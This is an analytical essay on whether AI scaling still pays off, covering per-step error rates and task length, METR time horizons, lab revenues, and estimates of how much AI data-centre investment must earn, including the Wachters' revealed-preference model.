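A model with a 1% error rate per step completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises that length to about 690 steps. On a test of single steps, the same improvement only raises the score from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like very little progress.

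*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests understate the value of further scaling. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant throughout the task, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

They then tested actual models on a deliberately simple task. Each model was given a list of words, each paired with a number, and on every turn it had to add the number for a named word to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size showed no sign of shrinking, but no model family had more than four sizes, too few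 to fit a scaling law.

The error rate in later turns also rose when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps they could complete in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100.

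Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found another departure from the simple formula. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the longer version every time, and longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the effect. Doubling a task's length can therefore make each step more likely to fail, as well as adding more steps. In other settings, a model that checks its work may do better than the formula predicts because it can recover from a mistake.

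Fogelson and colleagues treat the error rate as roughly proportional to the loss above the floor. On that basis, even if all the other assumptions held, going from 69 steps to 690 would take about 400,000 times the compute with the corrected Chinchilla constants, and nearly three million times with the original ones. Ten times the compute would lengthen tasks by about 50%. Long tasks make the benefits of scaling easier to see, but by this calculation each additional dollar of training compute still buys less than the one before.

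### Whether scores are flattening

Shukla (2025) claims in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* that scaling has already hit a wall. Shukla plotted scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against estimates of training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. The headline result is that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one to two percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives gains per tenfold increase of about 12 points at 10²⁵ operations, about 3 at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷, so the headline figure describes only part of the curve.

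The fit is weak. Shukla anchored the curve on just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. The paper also uses 0.34 as its exponent for compute, but in the Chinchilla formula that is the exponent for the number of parameters. The corresponding exponent for compute is about 0.155.

Shukla also treats a score of 90% as a proxy for AGI without arguing for it. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, which is the paper's estimate for Claude 4.1. By that standard, a model on sale in 2025 was already at the threshold, which is clearly not what Shukla believes. Exam-style questions don't test whether a model can learn a job or carry out a month-long project.

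Scores would also be expected to flatten on any test that stops at 100%. Fogelson and colleagues explain the shape with a simple formula, in which a question needs T correct tokens in a row and accuracy is e^(−L×T), where L is now only the loss above the floor. If a model starts with a loss of 0.23 above the floor and its compute is multiplied by 100 five times, the exponent of 0.18 implies that its accuracy on a question that needs 20 correct tokens rises from about 1% to 13%, 42%, 68%, 85% and 93%. The gains grow and then shrink, although the loss above the floor falls by the same proportion at every step.

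By Shukla's figures, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% takes about 5.6 times the compute. This adds only five percentage points, but it halves the number of wrong answers. Whether that is a poor return depends on what the answers are used for.

### Catching up with the frontier, or falling behind

Gundlach and colleagues asked what diminishing returns mean for developers with little money. They compared a hypothetical leading model, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" model whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. Their formula for the gap in loss is

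gap = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − A × (3.9^t × 3.6^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

where A is a constant, C₀ is the compute both start with and t is the number of years. The gap grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both models approach the same floor. With the older exponent of about 0.057 the peak comes after about ten years. Eventually, in this model, even exponentially growing investment buys almost no advantage.

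The paper's real-world evidence is mixed. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models and the best cheap ones had narrowed sharply. But when the researchers compared models by number of parameters instead of price, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they called the data inconclusive. They were also unsure whether their results applied to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that no body of human text contains. This is a major limitation because much of the recent progress has come from such methods.

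Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the earlier paper, have since narrowed its conclusion. They prove that a model with a fixed budget will eventually catch up on any measure of performance that has an upper limit. On a measure without one, the fixed-budget model generally catches up only if performance grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is extremely slow. Test scores have an upper limit but task length doesn't, even though both can depend on the same error rate.

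An example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose the leading model always makes half as many errors per step as its cheaper rival.

| | Rival's error rate | Leader's error rate | Success on a 10-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1% | 0.5% | 90.4% against 95.1% | 69 against 138 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.05% | 99.0% against 99.5% | 693 against 1,386 steps |

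The gap in success falls from nearly five points to half a point, while the gap in length grows tenfold. A programmer who checks the code every few minutes would eventually stop noticing which model wrote it, but a programmer who wanted to leave a model alone for a week would still pay for the better model. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where engines are still improving even though any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. So whether returns to compute have diminished may depend on the job the buyer has in mind.

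### Effects on people's work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with no AI. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, received grades 0.18 standard deviations higher and earned 16.1% more per minute. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators.

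A later experiment, published by Merali in 2025, included more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in models cut task time by 8%. Merali attributed 56% of that reduction to greater compute and 44% to better algorithms. The gains were smaller on tasks where the model had to work as an agent, using tools over several steps, than on plain analysis.

These results are valuable because they come from paid work, not from a test that developers might train for. A 12% gain in speed for ten times the compute is a modest return, but a model only has to be trained once, and millions of people can then use it. The experiments had people working alongside the models, so they can't measure the gains from a model reliable enough to do the whole task. The formula for long tasks implies that those gains would be the largest.

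### What recent models can do

Recent progress has been much faster than any of these estimates would suggest for compute alone. METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of long tasks, is usually given for a 50% success rate. In the original data from early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

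The growth rate of models' time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

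Increasing the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in human time, by the same factor may not be equally hard at every length, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The recent gains are more impressive as a result, because they are all in the harder range.

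In mathematics, scores have risen even more abruptly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard problems run by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the test saturated, so it can no longer measure how much the next increase in compute improves models.

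OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers the company's own research work. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These results are more informative than most tests because the tasks were real. But staff chose which tasks to hand over, and may have chosen differently in October than in March.

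Progress has been slowest on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This difference matters for any claim about general intelligence, and an average across all kinds of work would hide it.

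### How much of this came from compute

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. Forethought, citing Epoch AI, reports that training compute grows about fourfold a year and that better algorithms add a threefold gain, so effective compute grows about twelvefold. Under the Chinchilla exponents and the simple formula for independent errors, that increase would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by only about 50%. To account for tenfold growth, either the error rate on these tasks must fall much faster than the loss on ordinary text, or most of the gain must come from something the scaling laws leave out, and probably both are true.

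Reinforcement learning can quickly reduce errors in programming and mathematics while the loss on general text hardly changes. It also uses compute, but its returns may follow a different curve from those of pretraining. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to make good use of longer chains of reasoning.

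Those longer chains cost money every time someone uses the model. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published charts showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with both training compute and inference compute. As Forethought points out, the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much compute as the last. A lab might get the same improvement by spending an extra $1 billion on training or an extra 50 cents on every task. Training would be cheaper only if the model performed more than two billion tasks. If a test score is reported without the cost of inference, readers can't tell whether the model is better or simply had longer to work. OpenAI reports that its median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, so its success rate is presumably due in part to heavy spending on inference.

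GPT-5 is the clearest evidence against crediting all progress to larger training runs. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier. OpenAI had put more effort into further training of a smaller model, which gave better returns at the time. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. The comparison shows how much training methods had changed, though it doesn't imply that using less compute generally produces better models. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs afterwards.

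Better data and better surrounding software also raise scores without adding training compute. To isolate the effect of compute, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with the same methods and the same kind of data, then test them with the same amount of inference compute. Kaplan and Hoffmann did roughly this for loss. Nobody outside the labs can do it with frontier models, because each run is too expensive and the labs publish few details about their training methods. Researchers who study released models, including Merali, have to separate the effects statistically, which is difficult because larger models tend to be newer and to use better methods.

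There may be no single correct way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. If a new method triples the effect of compute and a lab also quadruples its compute, the combined gain is twelvefold, and neither change would have produced it alone. Dividing the credit is even harder if some methods only help at large scale. Labs also use compute to find better methods. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI itself might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, which would make part of the algorithmic progress a return on earlier compute. If a lab bought fewer chips because algorithms had become more important, its algorithms could improve more slowly.

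## Is the money coming back, and how much would have to?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter. The company went from an operating profit in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute contracts.

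Growth may have slowed by more than that. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run-rate revenue topped $65 billion in the second quarter. Third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate. If both figures count revenue the same way, an average month in the third quarter brought in only about 5% more than the best month of the second.

Even so, Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs than it was in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it lost about three cents per dollar of revenue. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, the Stanford economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) calculate that it lost $1.76 per dollar of revenue in 2025, and that OpenAI lost $1.60. They note that Uber lost less than half as much per dollar in 2016, and Amazon less than a fifth as much in 1999. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, so it must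 have lost about $8.1 billion and spent about $12.7 billion. Epoch AI's breakdown, which relied on projections, put its spending well below that, at $9.7 billion.

OpenAI finished the same quarter with $50 billion in net annualised revenue, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). "Net" presumably means after cloud partners take their share, whereas Anthropic counts the whole payment, so accounting may explain part of the gap between the two companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said growth slowed in the first half of the year. It picked up after the company launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

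Deutscher also reports that the $50 billion was 77% more than a year earlier, which is hard to believe. That growth would put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $28 billion in September 2025, more than twice its revenue for the whole year. Stan reports that OpenAI expects roughly $36 billion for 2026, which is a better guide. That is 2.8 times the 2025 figure, though OpenAI changed how it counts cloud sales in between.

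OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 80% a year. It also expects to burn $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. If revenue grew steadily, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. Revenue and cash burn together would come to a little over $1 trillion, enough to pay for the planned $856 billion of compute and infrastructure and leave about $180 billion for everything else.

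The plan therefore roughly adds up, but nearly half of the revenue comes in the last year. If revenue from 2027 onwards were 25% lower than planned and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn about $460 billion.

### Revenue at the cloud companies

Public-cloud revenue is growing quickly too. Goldman Sachs put its growth at more than 45% a year in mid-2026, according to 赵's article *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Customers had also signed up for about $1.69 trillion of future services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 152% more than a year earlier.

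The labs pay for some cloud services out of their own revenue, so adding cloud sales to lab revenue would count that money twice. Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was about 58% of its revenue.

This is worse when a lab loses money, because investors are paying part of its bills. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were about 2.6 times its revenue, so its suppliers could record sales that no ChatGPT user had paid for. The return for the whole industry is what customers outside it pay, and by autumn 2026 the two leading labs together were taking in just under $120 billion a year. A Microsoft shareholder can reasonably count OpenAI's rent as revenue, but that revenue depends on OpenAI's ability to keep paying.

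### What the hardware must earn each year

Economists work out how much an asset has to earn with a formula called the user cost of capital:

user cost = (required return + depreciation rate) × capital stock

Suppose a company owns chips worth $100 million that lose 25% of their value in a year, and its investors could earn 15% on something equally risky. To match that return, the chips must bring in $40 million that year, $25 million to replace the lost value and $15 million for the investors. If they bring in $30 million, the company makes a profit in the ordinary sense, but its investors would have done better elsewhere.

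A calculation posted online in July 2026 applied this formula to the five hyperscalers. They were on course to spend about $2.45 trillion on capex from 2024 to 2027. Roughly $800 billion of that value would have gone by the end of the period, leaving a stock of about $1.67 trillion. With the same two rates as in the example, the stock must earn

(0.15 + 0.25) × $1.67 trillion ≈ $667 billion a year

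Both rates are debatable, so the next table varies them. It uses the Wachters' capex figures for 2024 to 2026 and puts the remaining $1.09 trillion in 2027. It also assumes half a year's depreciation in the year of purchase, which gives a slightly larger stock than the July calculation.

| Depreciation per year | Stock left at end of 2027 | User cost at 8% return | At 15% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
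| 15% | $1.98 trillion | $455 billion | $593 billion | $791 billion |
| 25% | $1.70 trillion | $561 billion | $680 billion | $850 billion |
| 35% | $1.45 trillion | $625 billion | $726 billion | $872 billion |

If investors require a 15% return, cutting depreciation from 25% to 15% lowers the user cost by only 13%. The user cost would fall by a quarter if the stock stayed the same size, but slower depreciation means more of the stock survives, and investors want a return on all of it.

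The $667 billion is gross profit, which is revenue minus running costs such as electricity, maintenance and staff, but before subtracting depreciation, so revenue has to be higher. Goldman Sachs assumes that a gigawatt of data centres costs $42 billion to build and $836 million a year to run. At those prices, $2.45 trillion buys about 58 gigawatts, which would cost almost $50 billion a year to run, so the owners would need about $715 billion in revenue.

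If the owners rent the computers to labs, the labs' customers have to pay even more, because labs have other costs. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute bill, and it still made a small loss. If labs like Anthropic rented all of this capacity, their customers would need to pay about $1.2 trillion a year.

That is an extreme case, because the $2.45 trillion includes Amazon's warehouses and a lot of ordinary cloud equipment, and Meta and Google use many of their chips to sell advertising. The AI part of the target is probably well below $667 billion.

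### Targets from $300 billion to $6 trillion

Other estimates vary much more than those in the table. Goldman Sachs produced two in September 2026. In one, its analyst Ryan Hammond estimated that the largest American builders of AI infrastructure would need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). Peck reports that these companies haven't broken even yet.

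His colleague Eric Sheridan set a higher threshold, a 15% return on the $1.73 trillion that the five hyperscalers and SpaceX are expected to spend in 2026 and 2027. He assumed that 70% of the money goes on computing equipment that lasts five years and 30% on land and buildings that last 15. Most of the steps in the calculation are given, and the running costs below are the remainder.

| Step | Billions of dollars a year |
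|---|---|
| After-tax profit for a 15% return | 129.5 |
| The same profit before tax and interest | 164 |
| Depreciation | 276 |
| Running costs | 25 to 36 |
| Revenue needed | 465 to 476 |

Over 2028 to 2030 this comes to about $1.42 trillion. But Sheridan's 15% return requires less profit than the 15% in the user-cost formula. A 15% return on $1.73 trillion would be about $260 billion, twice the profit in the table. Sheridan seems to have applied the 15% to the assets' average value over their lives, which is roughly half of what they cost. Applying it to the full purchase price would raise the required revenue to about $635 billion a year.

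In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) estimate that the same six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it. This is the source of the widely reported gap of nearly $1 trillion. The gap alone is weak evidence of a bubble, because much of the hardware is less than two years old and any company that keeps building faster will show a gap like this even if every project eventually pays off.

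Their estimates of how much revenue the six companies would need are more useful. The companies would need $2.4 trillion over the next six years to break even on what they have already spent, and $3.8 trillion to match the return on their existing businesses. In the next year alone they would need $520 billion to $850 billion, or about three to four and a half times this year's AI revenue. This implies that this year's AI revenue is about $180 billion.

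Some published estimates of how much AI revenue would have to grow are wrong or misleading. Peck writes that it would have to grow three- or fourfold every year for ten years. Tripling this year's $180 billion ten times gives more than $10 quadrillion, many times the output of the world economy. Bernstein and Cummings write of a 13- to 45-fold increase in six years. The 13 appears to come from dividing a six-year total, $2.4 trillion, by a single year's revenue. Spread evenly over the six years, that total is $400 billion a year, a little more than double this year's revenue.

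The required revenue is much larger once future spending is included. The two economists expect the six companies to spend $5.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which would require $13.1 trillion to $18.7 trillion of revenue over ten years. In October they cited Callum Williams of The Economist, whose comparison of several such estimates suggested that companies would need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year by 2030, five to six times what they were making.

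A five- or sixfold increase in four years is growth of 50% to 57% a year, not far above the recent growth of the cloud business. But that multiple implies that AI revenue is already about $500 billion a year, so Bernstein and Cummings must be using a much broader measure here than in September. Starting from $180 billion, revenue would have to roughly double every year to reach the same total.

The highest figure comes from the consultancy Bain & Company, which thinks current investment implies an AI market of nearly $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to Blake (2026) in *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs*. Quinn (2026), in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout*, argues that AI must create new sources of growth because productivity gains alone can't justify the investment.

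| Estimate | Spending to be recovered | Return | What companies must earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (Hammond) | Large American builders' AI capex | Break-even | About $300 billion a year |
| Goldman Sachs (Sheridan) | $1.73 trillion, 2026–2027 | 15% | About $470 billion a year, 2028–2030 |
| User cost, July 2026 | $2.45 trillion, 2024–2027 | 15% | $667 billion a year, as gross profit |
| Bernstein and Cummings, past spending | $1.2 trillion since 2024 | From break-even to the return on existing businesses | $2.4–3.8 trillion over six years |
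| Bernstein and Cummings, with forecasts | Adds spending to 2030 | The same | $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years |
| Comparison in Bernstein and Cummings | Spending planned to about 2030 | Varies | $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030 |
| Bain, in Blake | Current pace of investment | Not stated | Nearly $6 trillion a year by 2031 |

Most of the difference comes from how many years of construction each estimate includes. If the hyperscalers stopped expanding after 2027, they would probably need about $500 billion to $700 billion a year in AI revenue. AI revenue of $180 billion growing at 45% a year would pass $500 billion in 2029. If they keep building as planned, they will need several times as much, and the same growth would bring in only about $800 billion in 2030. Sheridan left out the $4.14 trillion that Goldman expects the six companies to spend from 2028 to 2030, as well as about $3 trillion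 of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets.

### Whether AI must replace 250 million jobs

In *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, an October article on the technology site TechRadar, Collins (2026) claimed that AI infrastructure had cost $1.5 trillion so far and that earning this back might require replacing 250 million jobs. The United States has only 159 million people on payrolls.

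The number seems to come from *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, a blog post by the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026). Ivezic says AI companies need $2.5 trillion a year to justify today's spending, which could mean either 25 million or 250 million jobs. At $100,000 a job, $2.5 trillion equals the wages from 25 million jobs. To get 250 million, one must assume AI companies collect only a tenth of the wages their customers save. If they collected a third, the number would be 75 million.

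The share that AI companies keep is a reasonable worry, but the job count adds little. Customers also pay for AI that helps their staff do more or does work nobody was doing before. The comparison with American payrolls is too narrow, because the companies sell worldwide.

*The Economics of AI Scale*, from the investment firm PIMCO, expresses the same problem as a share of national income. If customers paid the AI industry $1.2 trillion a year entirely out of savings on labour, the share of American income that goes to workers would fall by four percentage points. That would be a very large change, though the share fell by five points between 2000 and 2010, when a lot of manufacturing moved to China. On the same assumptions, $2.5 trillion would lower it by about eight points.

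### How long the chips last

All these targets depend on how long a chip keeps generating revenue. Bernstein and Cummings report that technology companies generally expect five to six years, and Sheridan assumes five. Sceptics think three is more realistic, partly because Nvidia releases better chips every year.

In Sheridan's model, cutting the life of the computing equipment from five years to three raises yearly depreciation from $276 billion to about $440 billion. The revenue needed rises from about $470 billion a year to more than $630 billion. A mistake about chip lifetimes could therefore cost as much as all the pre-tax profit Sheridan allows for.

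A chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks. When a new chip does twice as much work for the same electricity, customers will pay less for an hour on the old one. The owner may keep running it anyway, because the purchase price is already spent and electricity costs little by comparison. But if the site can't get more power, the owner may do better to scrap working chips and use their electricity for new ones.

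Old chips hold their value fairly well while computing is scarce. According to the July calculation, resale prices for used chips fit a depreciation rate of about 15% a year. Those prices would probably fall quickly if the shortage ended.

### Cheap models and the airline comparison

Gary Marcus argued in the Financial Times in June that the industry will end up like the airlines, with small margins, intense competition, high expenses and a dependence on other companies' hardware (reported in Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*). He thinks labs are building more or less the same product and will have to compete on price.

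A price war could be very damaging. Sheridan's 15% return requires revenue of about $11.6 billion a year from each gigawatt, but running a gigawatt costs only about $0.84 billion. An owner with idle chips gains by accepting any price above the running cost, so if there were too many data centres, prices could fall a long way before anyone switched the machines off.

Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their developers publish the parameters. In the July calculation, these models are about eight months behind the leading ones and cost roughly a twentieth as much. Bernstein and Cummings mention that AT&T is moving more of its work to open models, and Ma reports that Microsoft has considered offering China's DeepSeek in one of its products.

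Open-weight models threaten the labs more directly than they threaten the hyperscalers. A customer who leaves Anthropic for DeepSeek still needs computers to run it, and may rent them from Amazon. But cheaper models often need fewer chips for the same task, and the hyperscalers would also lose money if a lab could no longer pay for the computing it has ordered. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon are worth $388 billion, which could be up to 23% of the three big cloud companies' $1.69 trillion of orders.

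The main reply to Marcus is that customers currently want more computing than anyone can supply. *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (金融界, 2026) reports that Goldman thinks compute prices are well above its long-run assumption. It also reports that investors increasingly accept that the capex of 2023 to 2025 is earning good returns, in some cases better than they expected. If a gigawatt of rented chips brings in $22.9 billion a year, as Morgan Stanley assumes, rents could fall by almost half before Sheridan's six companies missed their 15%.

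Existing orders also provide some protection. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet account for $1.22 trillion of the spending in Sheridan's model and would need about $1 trillion of revenue from it by 2030, equal to 59% of the orders they already have. For Alphabet, the share is 78%. 赵 cautions that the order totals include some commitments outside the cloud business, and that many of the orders come from a few labs that need to keep raising money.

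So far the evidence is against Marcus on prices. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year while cheap open models were available, and its loss per dollar of revenue almost disappeared. But today's shortage is weak evidence about 2029, because the hyperscalers are spending $1.73 trillion over two years partly to end it. Several companies responding to the same shortage could easily build too much together.

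### What buyers have gained so far

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, around the end of 2025. On average, they thought AI had raised their companies' labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a further 3.0% in 2026.

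These are impressions, and the effect on sales was smaller. The researchers also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, then calculated productivity from the answers. *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives revised figures from May, which show a gain of 0.6% in 2025 and an expected 1.8% in 2026. The researchers think revenue lags behind real improvements. Executives may also overestimate what they got for their money.

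The averages hide large differences between companies. The median company reported no gain in 2025. More than 40% of companies hadn't invested in AI, and 42% of those considered the technology too immature. About 85% planned to invest in 2026, but the median budget was only $35,000.

It is hard to tell whether the typical buyer gains more than it spends. For a worker who costs $100,000 a year, a 1.8% gain is worth $1,800. Median AI spending in 2026 was expected to be roughly $260 to $360 per employee, well below $1,800. But a few large companies spend far more than the rest, so dividing the average company's AI budget by its average number of employees gives about $3,000, which is more than the gain is worth.

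The survey also gives a rough idea of how much money is available to pay for data centres. American employers spend about $14 trillion a year on wages. If they took all the gains of 2025 and 2026 as savings on labour, they would save about $690 billion a year by the executives' own estimates, or about $345 billion by the revenue-based estimates. If the AI industry received a third of those savings, it would take in $115 billion to $230 billion a year. That is close to the hyperscalers' present AI revenue but well short of the $470 billion a year in Sheridan's estimate. Sales outside the United States would help, as would another few years of gains like those expected for 2026.

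Even the smaller estimates are high by the standards of some economists. Baslandze and colleagues cite a forecast by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Their revenue-based version of that measure rose by 0.5% in 2025 alone, and they expect 1.5% in 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Acemoglu because a company can raise its revenue by taking customers from a rival, which does nothing for the economy as a whole, and because the survey averages weight small and large firms equally.

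The gains may take longer to arrive than the chips last. Bernstein and Cummings note that electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in 1900 and took another 30 years to reach 80%. Factories had to rearrange their machines before they got most of the benefit. If companies need ten years to reorganise around AI, most of the chips installed in 2026 will be worthless before they finish. Cummings told Peck that he expects trillions of dollars of profits eventually, though too late to justify the present investment.

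### How society can gain while investors lose

Suppose companies spend $100 billion on data centres that provide services worth $300 billion to their customers, after running costs. If competition pushes the price down until customers pay only $80 billion, the investors lose $20 billion, the customers gain $220 billion, and society is $200 billion better off. Similarly, investors in fibre-optic cable in the 1990s correctly predicted the growth of the internet, but many of them still lost a lot of money.

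Innovators have usually kept only a small part of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that they captured about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in American business between 1948 and 2001. Their initial share was about 7%, and imitation eroded it by roughly 20% a year. An older study of 17 industrial innovations, by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues, found a smaller gap, with median returns of 25% for the innovating company and 56% for society.

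Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profit above a normal return on investment, so it doesn't apply directly to AI companies' revenue. An innovator could capture 2.2% of the benefit and still recover its costs in full. The estimate is therefore better evidence against extraordinary profits than against recovering costs. If it held for AI, the technology would have to produce benefits of about $4.5 trillion a year for investors to earn $100 billion a year above a normal return.

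Gains to buyers also don't guarantee a high social return, because the money could have paid for other things. Blake reports the economist Paul Krugman's argument that $8 billion invested outside AI could support more than 10,000 jobs, compared with about 100 in a data centre. Krugman is right to compare the social return on a data centre with that of the alternatives, but jobs are a poor measure of value, since a project that needs few workers leaves the others free to do something else.

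## Does the size of the investment show that general intelligence is coming?

The companies building data centres have presumably worked out how much revenue they need, and they keep raising their budgets anyway. Some people take this as a sign that AGI is near. Pueyo argues in *When Will We Make God?* that the hyperscalers wouldn't be investing so much if they expected AGI in 10, 20 or 30 years.

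The argument assumes that companies spend only what they expect to earn back, and that nothing short of AGI could earn back this much. To conclude that AGI is coming, one also has to assume that the companies are right. They know things that outsiders don't, such as how fast orders are growing and how well unreleased models perform. But strong orders are better evidence about next year's sales than about AGI.

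Wachter and Wachter have built an economic model to infer from the investment what managers must believe. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

### How the model works

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector follows the formula

output = productivity^(1−α) × capital^α

where α is capital's share of income, which the Wachters set at one third. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, so each further data centre adds less than the one before. Doubling productivity as well doubles output.

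Productivity in the AI sector can suddenly jump. More data centres then become worth building, and companies keep building until the last dollar only just pays for itself:

α × (productivity ÷ capital)^(1−α) = required return + depreciation

The left side is what one more dollar of capital produces in a year, and the right side is the user cost of capital, again with a required return of 15% and depreciation of 25%. Rearranging the condition gives the best amount of capital to own:

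capital = productivity × (α ÷ (required return + depreciation))^(1/(1−α))

Capital is therefore proportional to productivity. If companies want twice as much capital, and the required return and depreciation stay the same, then productivity has doubled. The Wachters can then estimate the jump in productivity from investment alone, without knowing what return the companies require.

They start from the five hyperscalers' 2022 capex of $155 billion and assume that it exactly replaced what wore out that year. At 25% depreciation, this implies a capital stock of $620 billion. They then treat the $2,452 billion of capex from 2024 to 2027 as the response to a single jump that happened before 2024. If the jump multiplies productivity by m, then

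2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

and m is about 2.7. In dollars, the companies spend $155 billion replacing old equipment in the first year and about $1,047 billion expanding the stock to $1,667 billion. Replacing a quarter of that larger stock in each of the next three years costs about $1,250 billion more.

Under the model, managers who expect a smaller jump than this are knowingly investing at a loss, and those who expect profits above the required return must expect a larger jump.

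### From one sector to the whole economy

The AI sector produced only about 3% of American output before the jump, so making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP. Jessica Wachter compared this increase, in annual terms, to the information technology boom of the 1990s, according to The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026).

The paper's higher figures come from further jumps. The Wachters assume a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same chance in 2030, which gives three scenarios.

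| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

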